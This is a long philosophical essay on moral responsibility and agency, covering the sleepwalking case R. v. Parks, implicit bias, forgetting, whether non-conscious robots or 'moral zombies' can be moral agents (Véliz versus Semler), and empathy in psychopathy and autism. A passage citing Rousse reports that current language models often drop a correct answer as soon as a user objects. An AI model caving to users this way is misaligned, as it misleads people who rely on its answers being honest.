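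The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Parks* (1992) describes the background. Parks had been working ten-hour days, had got into financial trouble by betting on horses and had stolen about $30,000 from his employer, who dismissed him. His parents-in-law knew about all this and supported him, and he was due to have supper at their house that day to discuss his problems. His mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant". Several of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking or other sleep problems.

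Five medical experts testified for the defence, and the prosecution called none to contradict them. They agreed that Parks had been sleepwalking, and that a sleepwalker cannot think, reflect or act voluntarily. A jury acquitted him of murder. According to Reuters' *Sleepwalking Man Acquitted Again*, the judge who later acquitted him of attempted murder said the prosecution had to prove that Parks was conscious. The higher courts upheld the acquittals.

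Levy says that Parks was not responsible because he did not know that he was stabbing an innocent person, or that she was begging him to stop. Parks therefore could not assess these facts in light of his affection for her. King and Carruthers agree that he was not responsible, but for a different reason. During sleepwalking, most of the cortex is inactive, including areas needed for decisions, and so is most of the network people use to evaluate things. Parks's actions therefore bypassed his values altogether. Unconscious processes in waking people often don't bypass their values, so if this explanation is right, we can learn little about those processes from his case.

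The courts asked whether Parks had acted voluntarily and, if not, whether the cause was a disease of the mind, so they did not have to choose between these explanations. In a similar case in 1991, English judges held that sleepwalking was such a disease, which led to a verdict of insanity. In *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, Grant and Spitz (1993) complain that the Canadian judges never considered why Parks attacked the people he did. He drove to a particular house rather than attacking whoever was nearest, and Grant and Spitz wonder whether a mind was directing him, even if not a conscious one. If so, King and Carruthers could not so easily excuse him on the ground that his values played no part. Levy could reply that a script would cover a familiar route, though this explains the drive better than the stabbing.

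Parks may also have had experiences while sleepwalking. According to *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, researchers in the 1960s largely dismissed reports of dreams during sleepwalking, because sleepwalking began in a stage of sleep that they considered mostly dreamless. Later researchers have taken such reports more seriously. In *Non-REM parasomnias* (2022), Longe, Omodan and colleagues found 16 studies of dreams and dreamlike thoughts in sleepwalking and related disorders. For *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, researchers recorded 79 episodes in 20 patients, who reported an experience after 56 per cent of the sleep-talking episodes.

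If Parks was having a vivid dream about burglars, he was phenomenally conscious throughout the attack, but most of us would still excuse him because he did not know whom he was stabbing.

### A biased choice of police chief

Cases like Parks's are rare, but Levy also applies his thesis to people who are awake, which gives it wider consequences. In a 2005 experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to compare a man and a woman as candidates for police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Participants gave more importance to whichever strength the man had, and they rated him as better qualified either way.

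Levy accepts that such a decision is sexist, but he denies that the people who made it are directly responsible for its sexism, assuming they would have rejected it if they had noticed it. They were conscious only of a plausible reason about qualifications, so they could check only that reason against their values. According to a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Levy also argues that many unconscious attitudes are mere associations, for example between men and careers, with no moral content that could reflect badly on anyone.

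In reply, the review also suggests that people could often become conscious of a biased attitude if they cared enough to look for it, so never doing so may show something about their values after all. This is plausible for someone who has hired only men for twenty years, but less so for the participants in the experiment, who each judged a single pair of candidates and had no pattern to notice.

King and Carruthers think people can be to blame for biased decisions. On one theory they discuss, an implicit stereotype is an ordinary belief that people would express if their other beliefs and their wish to look good did not hold them back. To support this theory, they cite evidence that people's stated attitudes move closer to their implicit ones when they have to answer quickly or while distracted. Even if stereotypes are only associations, someone who rejects a good candidate makes many other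 judgments along the way and ends up misjudging the candidate. An interviewer who hurriedly turns a man down because he "doesn't feel right for the job" can therefore deserve blame. Someone who decides on reflection not to employ black people is in a very different position, but they think both are blameworthy.

In *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, Caruso (2015) accepts Levy's thesis but argues that it excuses more people than Levy admits. In one experiment, 63 per cent of unhurried seminary students stopped to help a man slumped in a doorway, but only 10 per cent of those in a hurry did. Levy still holds the hurried students responsible, because they knew what they were doing. Caruso replies with an experiment in which people unscrambled sentences and then had to decide whether to interrupt a conversation. Of those whose sentences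 contained words about rudeness, 67 per cent interrupted, compared with 38 per cent of a control group. Caruso thinks the people who interrupted after reading those words probably had some other reason in mind and did not see themselves as rude.

King and Carruthers caution that there is no agreement about the nature or extent of such effects. Even if the effects are real, Levy has a fairly good answer. His thesis requires awareness of the facts that make an act wrong, which is often easier to have than awareness of its causes. People who know they are interrupting a conversation know the main thing that makes it rude, even if they don't know why they felt like doing it.

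### Forgetting and caring

"I didn't see you there" is usually a good excuse for bumping into someone. But people who forget a friend's birthday tend to feel guilty and apologise, and nobody thinks this is irrational. A defender of Levy's thesis can trace the blame to an earlier conscious failure, such as not bothering to put the date in a calendar. King and Carruthers object that people often forget to do that too.

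They also use an example from George Sher, who defends responsibility without awareness. Someone takes a dog on errands on a hot day and forgets it in the car. Forgetting the dog is worse than deciding to bring it, so blame for the decision can't account for all the blame for forgetting.

Nomy Arpaly defends a similar view about praise. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has a chance to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to the men hunting for him. Huck believes he ought to do it but can't bring himself to. Perhaps he is responding to Jim's humanity without realising it, and deserves credit for that. King and Carruthers say that Levy is committed to denying that Huck is responsible, but this isn't obvious. Huck knows that Jim will lose his freedom if the men catch him, and arguably this is the fact that makes it right to protect Jim, though Huck doesn't know that it does. Whether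 Levy can give him credit depends on how much a "suitable description" of the facts has to include.

King and Carruthers' own argument is about how information becomes conscious. At a noisy party, you may be absorbed in one conversation and still hear your name from across the room. Some part of your mind must have been monitoring the other conversations and picked out your name as important. King and Carruthers infer that the mind checks unattended information against a person's goals and values, and that only what seems important enough gets the person's attention. So the woman with the necklace may have forgotten her anniversary because reminders of it seemed less important than her plans with her friends. If she had cared more, she would probably have remembered. Her husband should be more understanding if she has had a terrible week at work than if she has been thinking about her fantasy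 football team.

Levy would say that a component of her mind, not she, made this judgment. King and Carruthers have a good reason to disagree, since the component was applying her own goals and values. But what gets her attention on one busy day may be a poor guide to what she values overall. The same account applies to parents who leave a small child in a hot car. King and Carruthers accept the unsettling implication that some of these plainly devoted parents may have lacked proper concern for their children at that moment. A defender of Levy could take this as a reason to doubt that the competition for attention shows what a person really cares about. King and Carruthers grant that we rarely know whether the thought of the child was active at all. If it wasn't, the lapse shows nothing about the parent's priorities.

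Whether a person was aware of a risk matters in criminal law, which usually counts people as reckless if they know they are taking a serious risk and as negligent if they don't know but should. King and Carruthers think that a person whose mind registers the risk and dismisses it before it becomes conscious falls somewhere between the two.

They think consciousness is important because conscious reflection brings more of a person's values to bear on a decision, and so often adds to the blame. It is worse to spend an evening working out the most hurtful thing to say than to snap the same words after a hard day. But they agree with Levy that awareness is what matters here, and that what it feels like to act is probably irrelevant.

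### Knowing that you are the one acting

You can be aware of the facts that make an act wrong and still not realise that you are the one doing it. In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián (2021) argues that responsible agents need first-person representations, the thoughts people express with "I".

In his example, a new test changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. Marta checks her nose in bad light, sees no change and goes to the cinema. On the way she hears a neighbour shout that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but not that she herself is. She can't be responsible for going out with the virus until she can think "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19".

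Learning more facts of the kind one could write down in a book might not give a machine self-consciousness. Sebastián adapts an argument of David Lewis's by imagining the robots C3PO and R2D2 in a room, one describing events aloud and the other beeping. Each knows every such fact about the room, including which robot is beeping. It seems that C3PO could know all this and still not know that it is C3PO.

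Marta's mistake excuses her for only one trip to the cinema, but a being that could never think of itself as "I" would never know that it was the one acting. If Sebastián is right, such a being could not be a moral agent. He thinks this is the most serious obstacle to responsible machines, since he sees no difficulty in a machine representing an act's consequences or whether the act is wrong.

Philosophers have not settled whether first-person thought requires conscious experience. Some use experience to explain such thought, and others try to explain it without experience. Farina suggests in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness* that the answer may also depend on what a self is.

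### Making up one's mind

Being able to answer for an act takes more than knowing that it is yours. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) calls this further capacity reflective self-consciousness and contrasts it with bare experience. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food and experiences that expectation, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence of food or decide that it was wrong to rely on it.

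If someone asks whether you believe the food truck is closed, you usually look at the truck rather than search your mind for a belief. When you answer, you make up your mind and commit yourself to a claim that you may later have to defend or withdraw. Rousse thinks that some desires are similar. Thirst just comes over you, but you want to learn the drums because you think it worthwhile, and you might stop wanting to if you changed your mind about that. People can also treat their own motives as something that merely happens to them. Someone who says "I'm going to lose my temper" may be making a prediction when they could have promised to keep calm.

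To be answerable for their beliefs, people must hold on to their commitments over time, notice when these conflict with each other or with new evidence, correct them because they were mistaken, and explain themselves when asked. Someone who drops a claim whenever others disapprove changes their answer without correcting it. Rousse criticizes current language models for this, as they often abandon a right answer as soon as a user objects.

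Rousse means that responsible people can step back when something goes wrong or when somebody challenges them, not that they deliberate all the time. The woman who forgot her anniversary could therefore be answerable for forgetting, even though she never thought about it. These capacities aren't enough for moral agency, in Rousse's view, because it also depends on people recognising one another as accountable.

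### Suffering without answerability, and the reverse

A being can suffer without meeting any of these conditions, as a newborn with colic does. Rousse therefore treats experience as a plausible basis for moral status, and reflective self-consciousness as the basis for agency.

It is harder to say whether a being could meet all the conditions and feel nothing. None of them is stated in terms of feeling. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) gives conditions for free will that don't refer to feeling either: acting on beliefs and desires, having alternatives to choose from, and controlling one's actions through those beliefs and desires. A sleepwalker does not meet them, but List thinks that a machine could. Levy says that even zombies would not lack any awareness. Rousse notes that Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have speculated about a system that has the competence of a reflective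 person but no experiences, and so would be a moral agent without moral status.

Rousse's own account makes such a system hard to accept. He describes answerability as "giving a damn" about what is so, a phrase he takes from John Haugeland. But he says that a system without experiences could not give a damn, because it could not care about being wrong or being wronged. If both claims are true, and "giving a damn" means the same thing in each, the system is not fully answerable.

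One possible reply is that answerability requires only a steady drive to get things right, which is how Rousse describes the motivation a machine would need. A zombie could have that drive, and it would then correct its mistakes as reliably as anyone. It is less clear whether it could also see what is wrong with cruelty.

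## Can a being that feels nothing grasp moral reasons?

A being that had never felt anything could still know that being burned makes people scream, that they will do almost anything to avoid it, and that nearly everyone condemns burning people for fun. Would it understand what is wrong with cruelty? Levy thinks responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness, and Madva disputes this in *Equal Rights for Zombies* (2019). The most direct exchange on the question is between Carissa Véliz, who thinks a being without feelings could not be a moral agent, and Jen Semler, who thinks it could.

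### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as human moral agents do but feel nothing. A moral zombie gives to charity, protects vulnerable people, and sometimes insults or betrays them. It does not rejoice when it saves a life or feel guilty when it takes one. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such creatures doing a great deal of good and harm, but so do hurricanes. She asks whether we can make sense of them as moral agents, and argues roughly as follows:

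1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A being can act for a moral reason only if it values something.
3. A being can value something only if it can feel pleasure and pain.
4. Moral zombies cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. So moral zombies are not moral agents.

Premise 1 comes from the definition of a moral agent, and premise 4 from the definition of a moral zombie. Véliz supports premise 2 by saying that a reason is something that matters to the moral agent. Suppose a robot offers to carry your shopping whenever it sees you struggling. She thinks that your aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. On premise 3, she says that the "values" of a machine without feelings are at most items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each.

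Véliz also argues that you must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to inflict it. When people consider doing something, they imagine how it would affect others, and they may flinch at the thought of injuring someone because they remember what an injury feels like. Suppose a moral zombie that has never felt pain is standing on your foot, and you ask it to move because it is hurting you. Véliz doubts that it would be responding to the reason you gave, even if it moved at once.

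These arguments would exclude different beings. A woman who lost all feeling at forty would still remember what a burn is like, so she would have the knowledge Véliz asks for. But she could no longer feel pleasure or pain, so according to premise 3 she would no longer value anything.

Véliz makes agency depend on sentience, not on consciousness in general, because she thinks pleasure, pain and emotion are the experiences that matter most for it. Her argument therefore excludes Vulcans as well as zombies. A Vulcan doctor might sit up all night with a patient because it judges that the patient's life is important. The doctor is conscious and has thought carefully about what to do with its life, but it never feels good or bad. According to premise 3, it does not value the patient's life, so it is not acting for a moral reason. This is hard to believe, because the doctor has reflected on its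 values and endorsed them, so they don't seem to be mere items on a list. Anyone who thinks the doctor is a moral agent should reject premise 3, but could still think that moral agents need some kind of experience.

Himma defends that broader claim in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, where he says that moral agents must be able to choose freely and tell right from wrong. Telling right from wrong involves understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, such as not harming innocent people, and seeing which principles apply to a situation. For example, a moral agent can see that this principle applies to pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger. Himma also counts people, but not dogs, as rational agents, because only people can deliberate about reasons.

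He admits that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he thinks they all presuppose it. One reason he gives is that it seems irrational to praise or censure a being that can't feel pride or shame. This is a reason to think that accountability requires feeling, but it doesn't show that deliberation does. Dogs have experiences but can't deliberate, so the ability to deliberate must come from something else, and a being without experiences might have that too.

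### Acting on beliefs and desires

Semler tries to show that the builders of her non-conscious robot could give it everything a moral agent needs, starting with the ability to act. On the standard theory of action, you act intentionally if your beliefs, desires and intentions cause what you do in the right way. Semler argues that these states often don't feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, but she need not feel any longing for it.

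The robot can have desires on the functional account of desire, just as a zombie can. Some philosophers instead define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler objects that if getting what you want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be different from the desire, since causes are different from their effects. This objection isn't decisive, because these philosophers could say that to want something is to enjoy the thought of it, whatever you feel when you get it.

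A critic can also point out that Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious. Some of their mental states have no feel, but it doesn't follow that a being could have beliefs and desires if all its states lacked feel. Perhaps Thea's desire for the marker counts as a desire only because it serves something she cares about, such as teaching, and caring about teaching may involve feeling. Semler considers a version of this worry and doubts that the desire to share one's knowledge has any particular feel either. She also notes that belief doesn't seem to require experience on any of the most popular theories. Her case that action doesn't require experience is therefore about as good as those theories, and most philosophers would probably grant it.

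What if only conscious intentional acts count towards moral agency? Semler replies that much of what conscious people do might not count either.

Semler does not think that current AI systems meet even this first condition. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), her doctoral thesis, supervised by Véliz and Alison Hills, she argues that they cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states. Her objection is not that they lack consciousness.

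### Having the concept of wrongness

Moral agents also need moral concepts. Semler says that having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately, though she sets the standard fairly high. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule, such as the rule against hitting other children, from a mere convention, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school.

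Some important moral concepts, such as equality, have no obvious connection with experience, but the concept of pain clearly has one. Semler points out, however, that people also think about pain from the outside, as when somebody else has a toothache. A robot that feels nothing could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that it is bad to cause it. The robot would not know what pain feels like, but Semler thinks it would know enough to work out its obligations and fulfil them.

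Raffaele Rodogno thinks the robot would be missing something essential. According to Semler, Rodogno holds that we can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly only if we have learned to tell when certain emotions are called for. On this kind of view, judging that a betrayal was wrong partly means judging that it calls for emotions such as anger or guilt. Rodogno compares wrongness with the colour red, using the example of a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from anything she touches. She can sort tomatoes from cucumbers and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno says she can't grasp why some colours make people feel calm or happy, because the colours have these effects through how they look. He thinks a being without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what wrongness is.

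Semler replies that it is too demanding to say that the blind woman lacks the concept of red because she can't draw a few conclusions. In any case, she could learn that blue calms people and study what happens in their brains when it does. She might guess that people connect red with anger because blood and fire are red. Semler also sees no reason to assume that a being without emotions would use the word "wrong" incorrectly, since a zombie would use it just as humans do.

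Rodogno could say that the blind woman's concept is second-hand. Her device is useful only because sighted people have decided which frequencies to call red. If nobody had ever seen, there would have been no reason to group those frequencies together. A robot that learned about wrongness from human examples might depend on human feelings in a similar way. If so, it would be most likely to make mistakes in cases that no human had considered. A full zombie would presumably handle new cases as well as people do, but that may be because it is a copy of beings with feelings.

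This would make feelings important to how people came by the concept of wrongness, but a being may be able to use a concept that it could not have invented. Most people who talk about quarks, for example, depend on physicists for the concept. Rodogno also argues that people need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness as they grow up. Semler replies that another being might learn it from examples or definitions.

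The comparison with red is also open to question. Almost everyone agrees that red has something to do with how things look, but there is much more disagreement about whether wrongness has anything to do with how people feel. Kantians think reason is enough to show us our duties, so they need not accept the comparison. Rodogno's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already explain morality in terms of emotion.

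### Choosing a way home

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. In her example, Aleks is choosing between two ways home. Path A is quicker, but taking it will injure a bystander. Nobody gets hurt if he takes path B, which is longer. Aleks needs to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against path A, and be able to change his plans because of it. If he is responding to this reason, he will take path B, but he might well take path A if the bystander went indoors.

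People can have one of these abilities without another. Someone who is bad at reading faces may not notice that they are hurting you, but will stop as soon as you tell them.

Semler thinks that Aleks could do all this without feeling anything. A friend could tell him about the danger to the bystander, and he could weigh it against the few minutes he would save. People often make moral decisions in this detached way. Semler says that if we found out that someone had made a long series of careful moral decisions without any influence from feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also make people behave worse. Ronald Arkin, for instance, suggests that robot weapons might act more ethically than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

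Véliz would say that an agent must be able to feel the pull of a reason. Without feelings, Aleks might only be following an instruction to avoid injuring people. In support, she says that a killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences of its actions, and that a chess program can't switch itself off because it has decided that chess is frivolous. She also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. This is less true of current language models, which often change their answers when users argue with them.

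But a moral zombie can do all of these things. By definition it behaves as people do, so some moral zombies will become pacifists and others will give up chess. A program can't question its goals, which is a good reason to deny that it is a moral agent, but that reason doesn't apply to the zombie. Véliz has to rely entirely on the zombie's lack of feeling to deny that it is a moral agent.

Much the same is true of Véliz's argument about rules. She says programmers can only give an algorithm proxies for moral reasons. They might tell it not to make people cry, but then it would refuse to vaccinate children. They could add an exception for vaccinations, but it would still go wrong in the next case they hadn't thought of.

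Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed this kind of argument in a 2015 paper against autonomous weapons. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they reason that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write it down as a complete list of principles, and that nobody could. They draw on John McDowell, who argued that applying any set of rules mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. They leave open what moral judgement requires instead, but mention phenomenal consciousness and practical wisdom as possibilities.

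Philosophical Disquisitions objects that machines can now learn their own principles from large numbers of examples, so nobody needs to write the principles down. Semler makes the more basic point that a problem with writing down rules is about programming, not consciousness. She is right, because her robot need not work from a moral rulebook any more than a person does. Writing with Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves later argued that robots can't act for reasons because they lack consciousness, but Semler says they don't explain why lacking consciousness would prevent robots from doing so.

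Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also object that a machine would not be acting for the right reasons even if it always did the right thing. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that does so only 5 per cent of the time. We might well prefer to use the machine, but its better record doesn't make it a moral agent. A fence along a cliff also saves lives without acting for reasons. The machine's moral agency depends on whether it treats the danger to civilians as a reason, which brings us back to the disagreement about Aleks.

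### Explaining why it is wrong

Someone who followed a good moral rulebook could do the right thing for a lifetime without understanding why it was right. Semler takes her account of understanding from Hills, who lists six abilities. In Aleks's case, they would be the abilities to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong to take path A
- explain this in his own words
- conclude that it is wrong from the fact that he would injure a bystander to save a few minutes
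- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as cycling through a crowd to get to the cinema on time
- give the right explanation when someone tells him that taking path A is wrong
- give the right explanation in the similar case.

Semler says that none of these abilities requires feeling, because each is a matter of reasoning and applying moral concepts to new situations. A zombie that has hurt someone can explain why this was wrong and offer to compensate the victim. She asks why we should refuse to hold it responsible just because it doesn't know what being hurt feels like.

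A critic can reply that the zombie's explanation is incomplete. Injuring the bystander is wrong partly because it would hurt, but that leaves open why hurting is bad. Kahane's answer is that suffering is bad because of how it feels. The zombie can repeat these words, but it doesn't know how suffering feels. It knows that pain is bad and roughly what kind of fact makes it bad, but it doesn't grasp the fact itself. Similarly, a man who speaks no Finnish can learn which Finnish jokes make people laugh, and even that one of them depends on a pun, without getting the joke.

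Semler might answer that moral agents don't need to understand everything. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor say that they must understand moral life in a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense", and she doubts that most people do. Paulina Sliwa holds that feelings give people a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong, but she also allows that there are other ways to gain moral understanding. So the robot might have a thinner understanding than most people and still have enough. (Some philosophers think that moral understanding requires affective empathy in particular. They rely largely on evidence about psychopathy and autism.)

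### Caring about other people

Perhaps the robot could understand why it should take path B and still have no motivation to take it. Véliz calls her view Humean, because David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act morally and that people also need sentiments or passions. She quotes David Shoemaker, who says that without emotions "all options are on an equal footing".

Semler grants that feelings strongly motivate human beings, who enjoy helping others and feel guilty when they fail to help. But she points out that most philosophers reject the theory that we do everything for our own pleasure. Sometimes people do the right thing because it is right, even if they get no pleasure from it. This is true, but Véliz can accept it. Her claim that people who felt nothing could not care about anyone doesn't imply that people help others in order to feel good.

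Semler replies that her robot can want other people to be well off, and that this desire can move it to help them. It might be less selfish than most people, since it gets no enjoyment from satisfying its desires about itself. It would prefer some options to others, because it would want some outcomes more than others. Followers of Hume can accept all this if they define desires by what they do, as many now do. Hume's point that beliefs can't motivate without desires would still hold, but it wouldn't count against the robot, which would have desires.

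Véliz thinks machines have "drives" only in a manner of speaking, because they feel no pull towards anything. This view has some merit, since a robot that relieved pain as blindly as Radioman turns on radios would not care about the people it helped. But Semler's robot believes that relieving pain is good and can defend this belief at length. If it really understands what is good about relieving pain, it has what Quinn thought Radioman lacked. So whether it can care about people may depend on whether it can understand what happens to them.

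### Some idea of what pain is like

Véliz thinks a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain, as long as it has "a sense of what pleasure and pain are like". Someone who has never given birth, for example, can still sympathise with a woman in labour and want to help her.

Véliz requires only that a being has felt something unpleasant at some time, and many of Semler's examples don't count against that requirement. Semler says a man can understand why it matters how women are treated at work, though he has never been a woman. In another of her examples, Cillian has some understanding of disloyalty even before a friend betrays him. People know why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler also cites Lidal Dror, who argues that people outside an oppressed group can know that its members are hurt, and perhaps how much, without knowing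 exactly what the hurt feels like. These examples show that people can understand a wrong without having suffered it, but everyone in them has felt something unpleasant.

Semler admits that she has not shown that moral understanding is possible without any consciousness at all, but she offers a reason to doubt that a small amount of experience could make the difference. Mel has felt ordinary sadness. If she tells a friend with depression that she therefore understands what the friend is going through, the friend can reasonably object. Semler concludes that Mel's sadness is not what enables her to understand depression. Mel presumably has to learn about it by listening or reading, as the robot would. If sadness helps so little with understanding depression, it is hard to see how a stubbed toe could help anyone understand torture.

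It is hard for Véliz to say how much experience a moral agent needs. Most people don't know what torture is like, so requiring that knowledge would mean that most people are not moral agents. But if having stubbed a toe is enough, it is not obvious why a moral agent needs to have felt any pain at all.

Véliz can still reply that a little experience helps in a way that no amount of information can. Someone who has eaten only mild curries doesn't know what the hottest one tastes like, but they know the sensation it would have more of. Someone who had never tasted anything wouldn't know even that. Mel was wrong to think that her own sadness was enough, but it gives her some idea of what depression might be a much worse form of, and her friend can then tell her how much worse it is. The friend could tell the robot too, but the robot would learn only that depression ranks higher than sadness on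 a scale of bad things.

Semler's other reply is that the robot can get the information it needs in other ways. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Semler uses the example against Rodogno, since philosophers who discuss it seem to assume that Mary has the concept of red before she leaves the room. But many of them also think that she learns something when she first sees red. If so, there is something about colour that she could not learn from books, and there may be something about pain that the robot could not learn from people's reports. The example supports Semler on whether the robot has the concept of pain, but it partly supports Véliz on whether the robot fully understands pain.

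Jo Cameron, who feels no pain and hardly any fear or sadness, is a real case close to the one they disagree about. She is clearly a moral agent. If Véliz's requirement meant that moral agents must have felt bodily pain, Cameron would be a counterexample. Véliz could reply that pleasure and a few faintly unpleasant feelings are enough to give someone a sense of what suffering is. But it seems unlikely that Cameron would stop being a moral agent if even these faint bad feelings disappeared. Her case doesn't show that a being with no feelings at all could be a moral agent, since she has plenty of good feelings.

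### The burden of proof

Semler says that her argument is "not definitive". No known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that there could be one is partly speculation. She thinks she has at least shifted the burden of proof to people who say that moral agents must be conscious. They need more evidence than the fact that every moral agent so far has been conscious. Every moral agent so far has also been made of living cells, and that doesn't show that moral agents must be.

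Véliz cautions that if people start treating algorithms as moral agents, the companies that make and use them may escape blame for the harm they do. This practical concern is a good reason not to blame an algorithm in place of its makers, but it is irrelevant to whether a moral zombie could be a moral agent. In any case, a company could share responsibility with a machine.

Semler says that defenders of the consciousness requirement have two things to explain. One is why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough. They have a fairly good answer, which is that a being that doesn't know how pain feels doesn't fully understand why it is bad.

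It is harder to explain why having felt pain should help anyone understand morality in general. Suppose a zombie has promised to pass on an inheritance and is thinking of keeping some of the money, which the heir would never miss. It knows that the money belongs to someone else and that it gave its word. It is hard to see what feeling pain would teach it about its duty. Promises and property might not matter if nobody ever felt anything, but the zombie lives among people who do feel, and it can know that promises and property matter to them. Its lack of feeling seems to leave a serious gap in its understanding of cruelty and a much smaller one in its understanding of fraud.

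Even a zombie that tortured someone would know that its victim was desperate for the torture to stop, and that this made stopping urgent. That knowledge seems enough to oblige the zombie to stop, even if it could not fully grasp why. Whether it would deserve blame is less clear. In her thesis, Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. She thinks a being without feelings could be responsible too, but she expects disagreement from philosophers who explain responsibility in terms of emotions such as resentment and guilt.

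## Empathy and moral emotion: evidence from people who lack them

Zombies and non-conscious robots are imaginary, so nobody can check what Véliz and Semler say about them. But some real people feel unusually little when they see someone suffer. If affective empathy is what connects people with moral reasons, these people should find it hard to be moral agents.

Followers of Hume often expect this, while followers of Kant think that reason is enough.

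### Kennett's argument from autism

Psychopaths seem to support Hume. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist. Some items concern feelings and relationships, such as superficial charm, manipulativeness, and having little remorse or empathy. Others concern conduct, such as impulsiveness, irresponsibility and crime from an early age. Many psychopaths are good at working out what other people think. If they are nevertheless indifferent to right and wrong, their lack of empathy is an obvious explanation.

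Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, challenged this explanation by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Her argument, which Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, sets out before criticising it, goes roughly like this:

1. Psychopaths are amoral, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy, but they are not amoral.
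3. So a lack of empathy doesn't explain why psychopaths are amoral.
4. And since autistic people are moral agents, moral agency doesn't require empathy.

Kennett limits her claims about autism to people whom clinicians describe as high-functioning. She thinks that these people are moral agents because they have what she calls "reverence for reason", and that psychopaths are amoral because they lack it.

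Some philosophers would reject premise 2 because they doubt that autistic people are full moral agents. According to Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), Barnbaum holds that autistic people have no moral capacity, while Nathan Stout says only that they struggle with the finer points of moral judgment. Barnbaum's view is very hard to believe. The paper *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* points to much evidence that at least many autistic people understand morality and that others rightly hold them accountable.

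The other half of premise 2 is weaker. Bollard objects that "empathy" covers both cognitive and affective empathy, and that autistic people mainly have trouble with the cognitive kind, which involves working out what others feel. Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old, left his family at a Mexican border town and walked ten miles back to their hotel without telling anyone. It didn't occur to him that they would worry, but this doesn't show that he wouldn't have cared if it had.

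Two experiments support Bollard's objection. In one, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but those who noticed reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as other children. In the other, autistic people were worse at judging from photographs what someone was feeling, but once told, they reacted emotionally as strongly as non-autistic people.

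In 2014, Elisa Aaltola answered Kennett in much the same way, arguing that psychopaths lack affective empathy and autistic people have it. If so, the comparison supports Hume after all. Bollard adds that affective empathy is a crucial part of how autistic people come to act out of reverence for reason. This is plausible, since you can want to act on good reasons without knowing that a stranger's distress is one of them. A Kantian would reply that you can find this out by asking whether you could accept everyone ignoring such distress, including your own.

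### Empathy in autistic people

Later research supports the distinction between the two kinds of empathy, but also suggests that many autistic people have somewhat less of the affective kind. In Fatima's 2023 meta-analysis of 35 studies, autistic people scored on average 1.26 standard deviations lower than non-autistic people on cognitive empathy and 0.58 lower on affective empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, about one non-autistic person in ten has less cognitive empathy than the average autistic person, and more than one in four has less affective empathy.

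Brett and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy and Autism*, asked 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic people separate questions about sharing other people's good and bad feelings. Autistic people reported sharing good feelings much less, by about one standard deviation. The gap for bad feelings was half as large, and bad feelings matter more here because the argument is mostly about why people refrain from hurting each other. Autistic people also varied more than non-autistic people in affective empathy, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

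Other findings on empathy in autism conflict. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* (2024) reports that 34 autistic people had less affective and cognitive empathy than a comparison group of 33. The autistic participants also reacted less strongly when they imagined the same events happening to themselves, which accounted for at least part of the difference. They may have had weaker emotions in general rather than a particular lack of concern for others. Some researchers have found normal or heightened affective empathy in autistic people. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) suggests that results differ partly because some studies measure concern for a suffering person, some measure the observer's own anxiety, and others combine the two. The distinction matters morally because someone who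 can't bear to watch an injured cyclist may walk away instead of helping.

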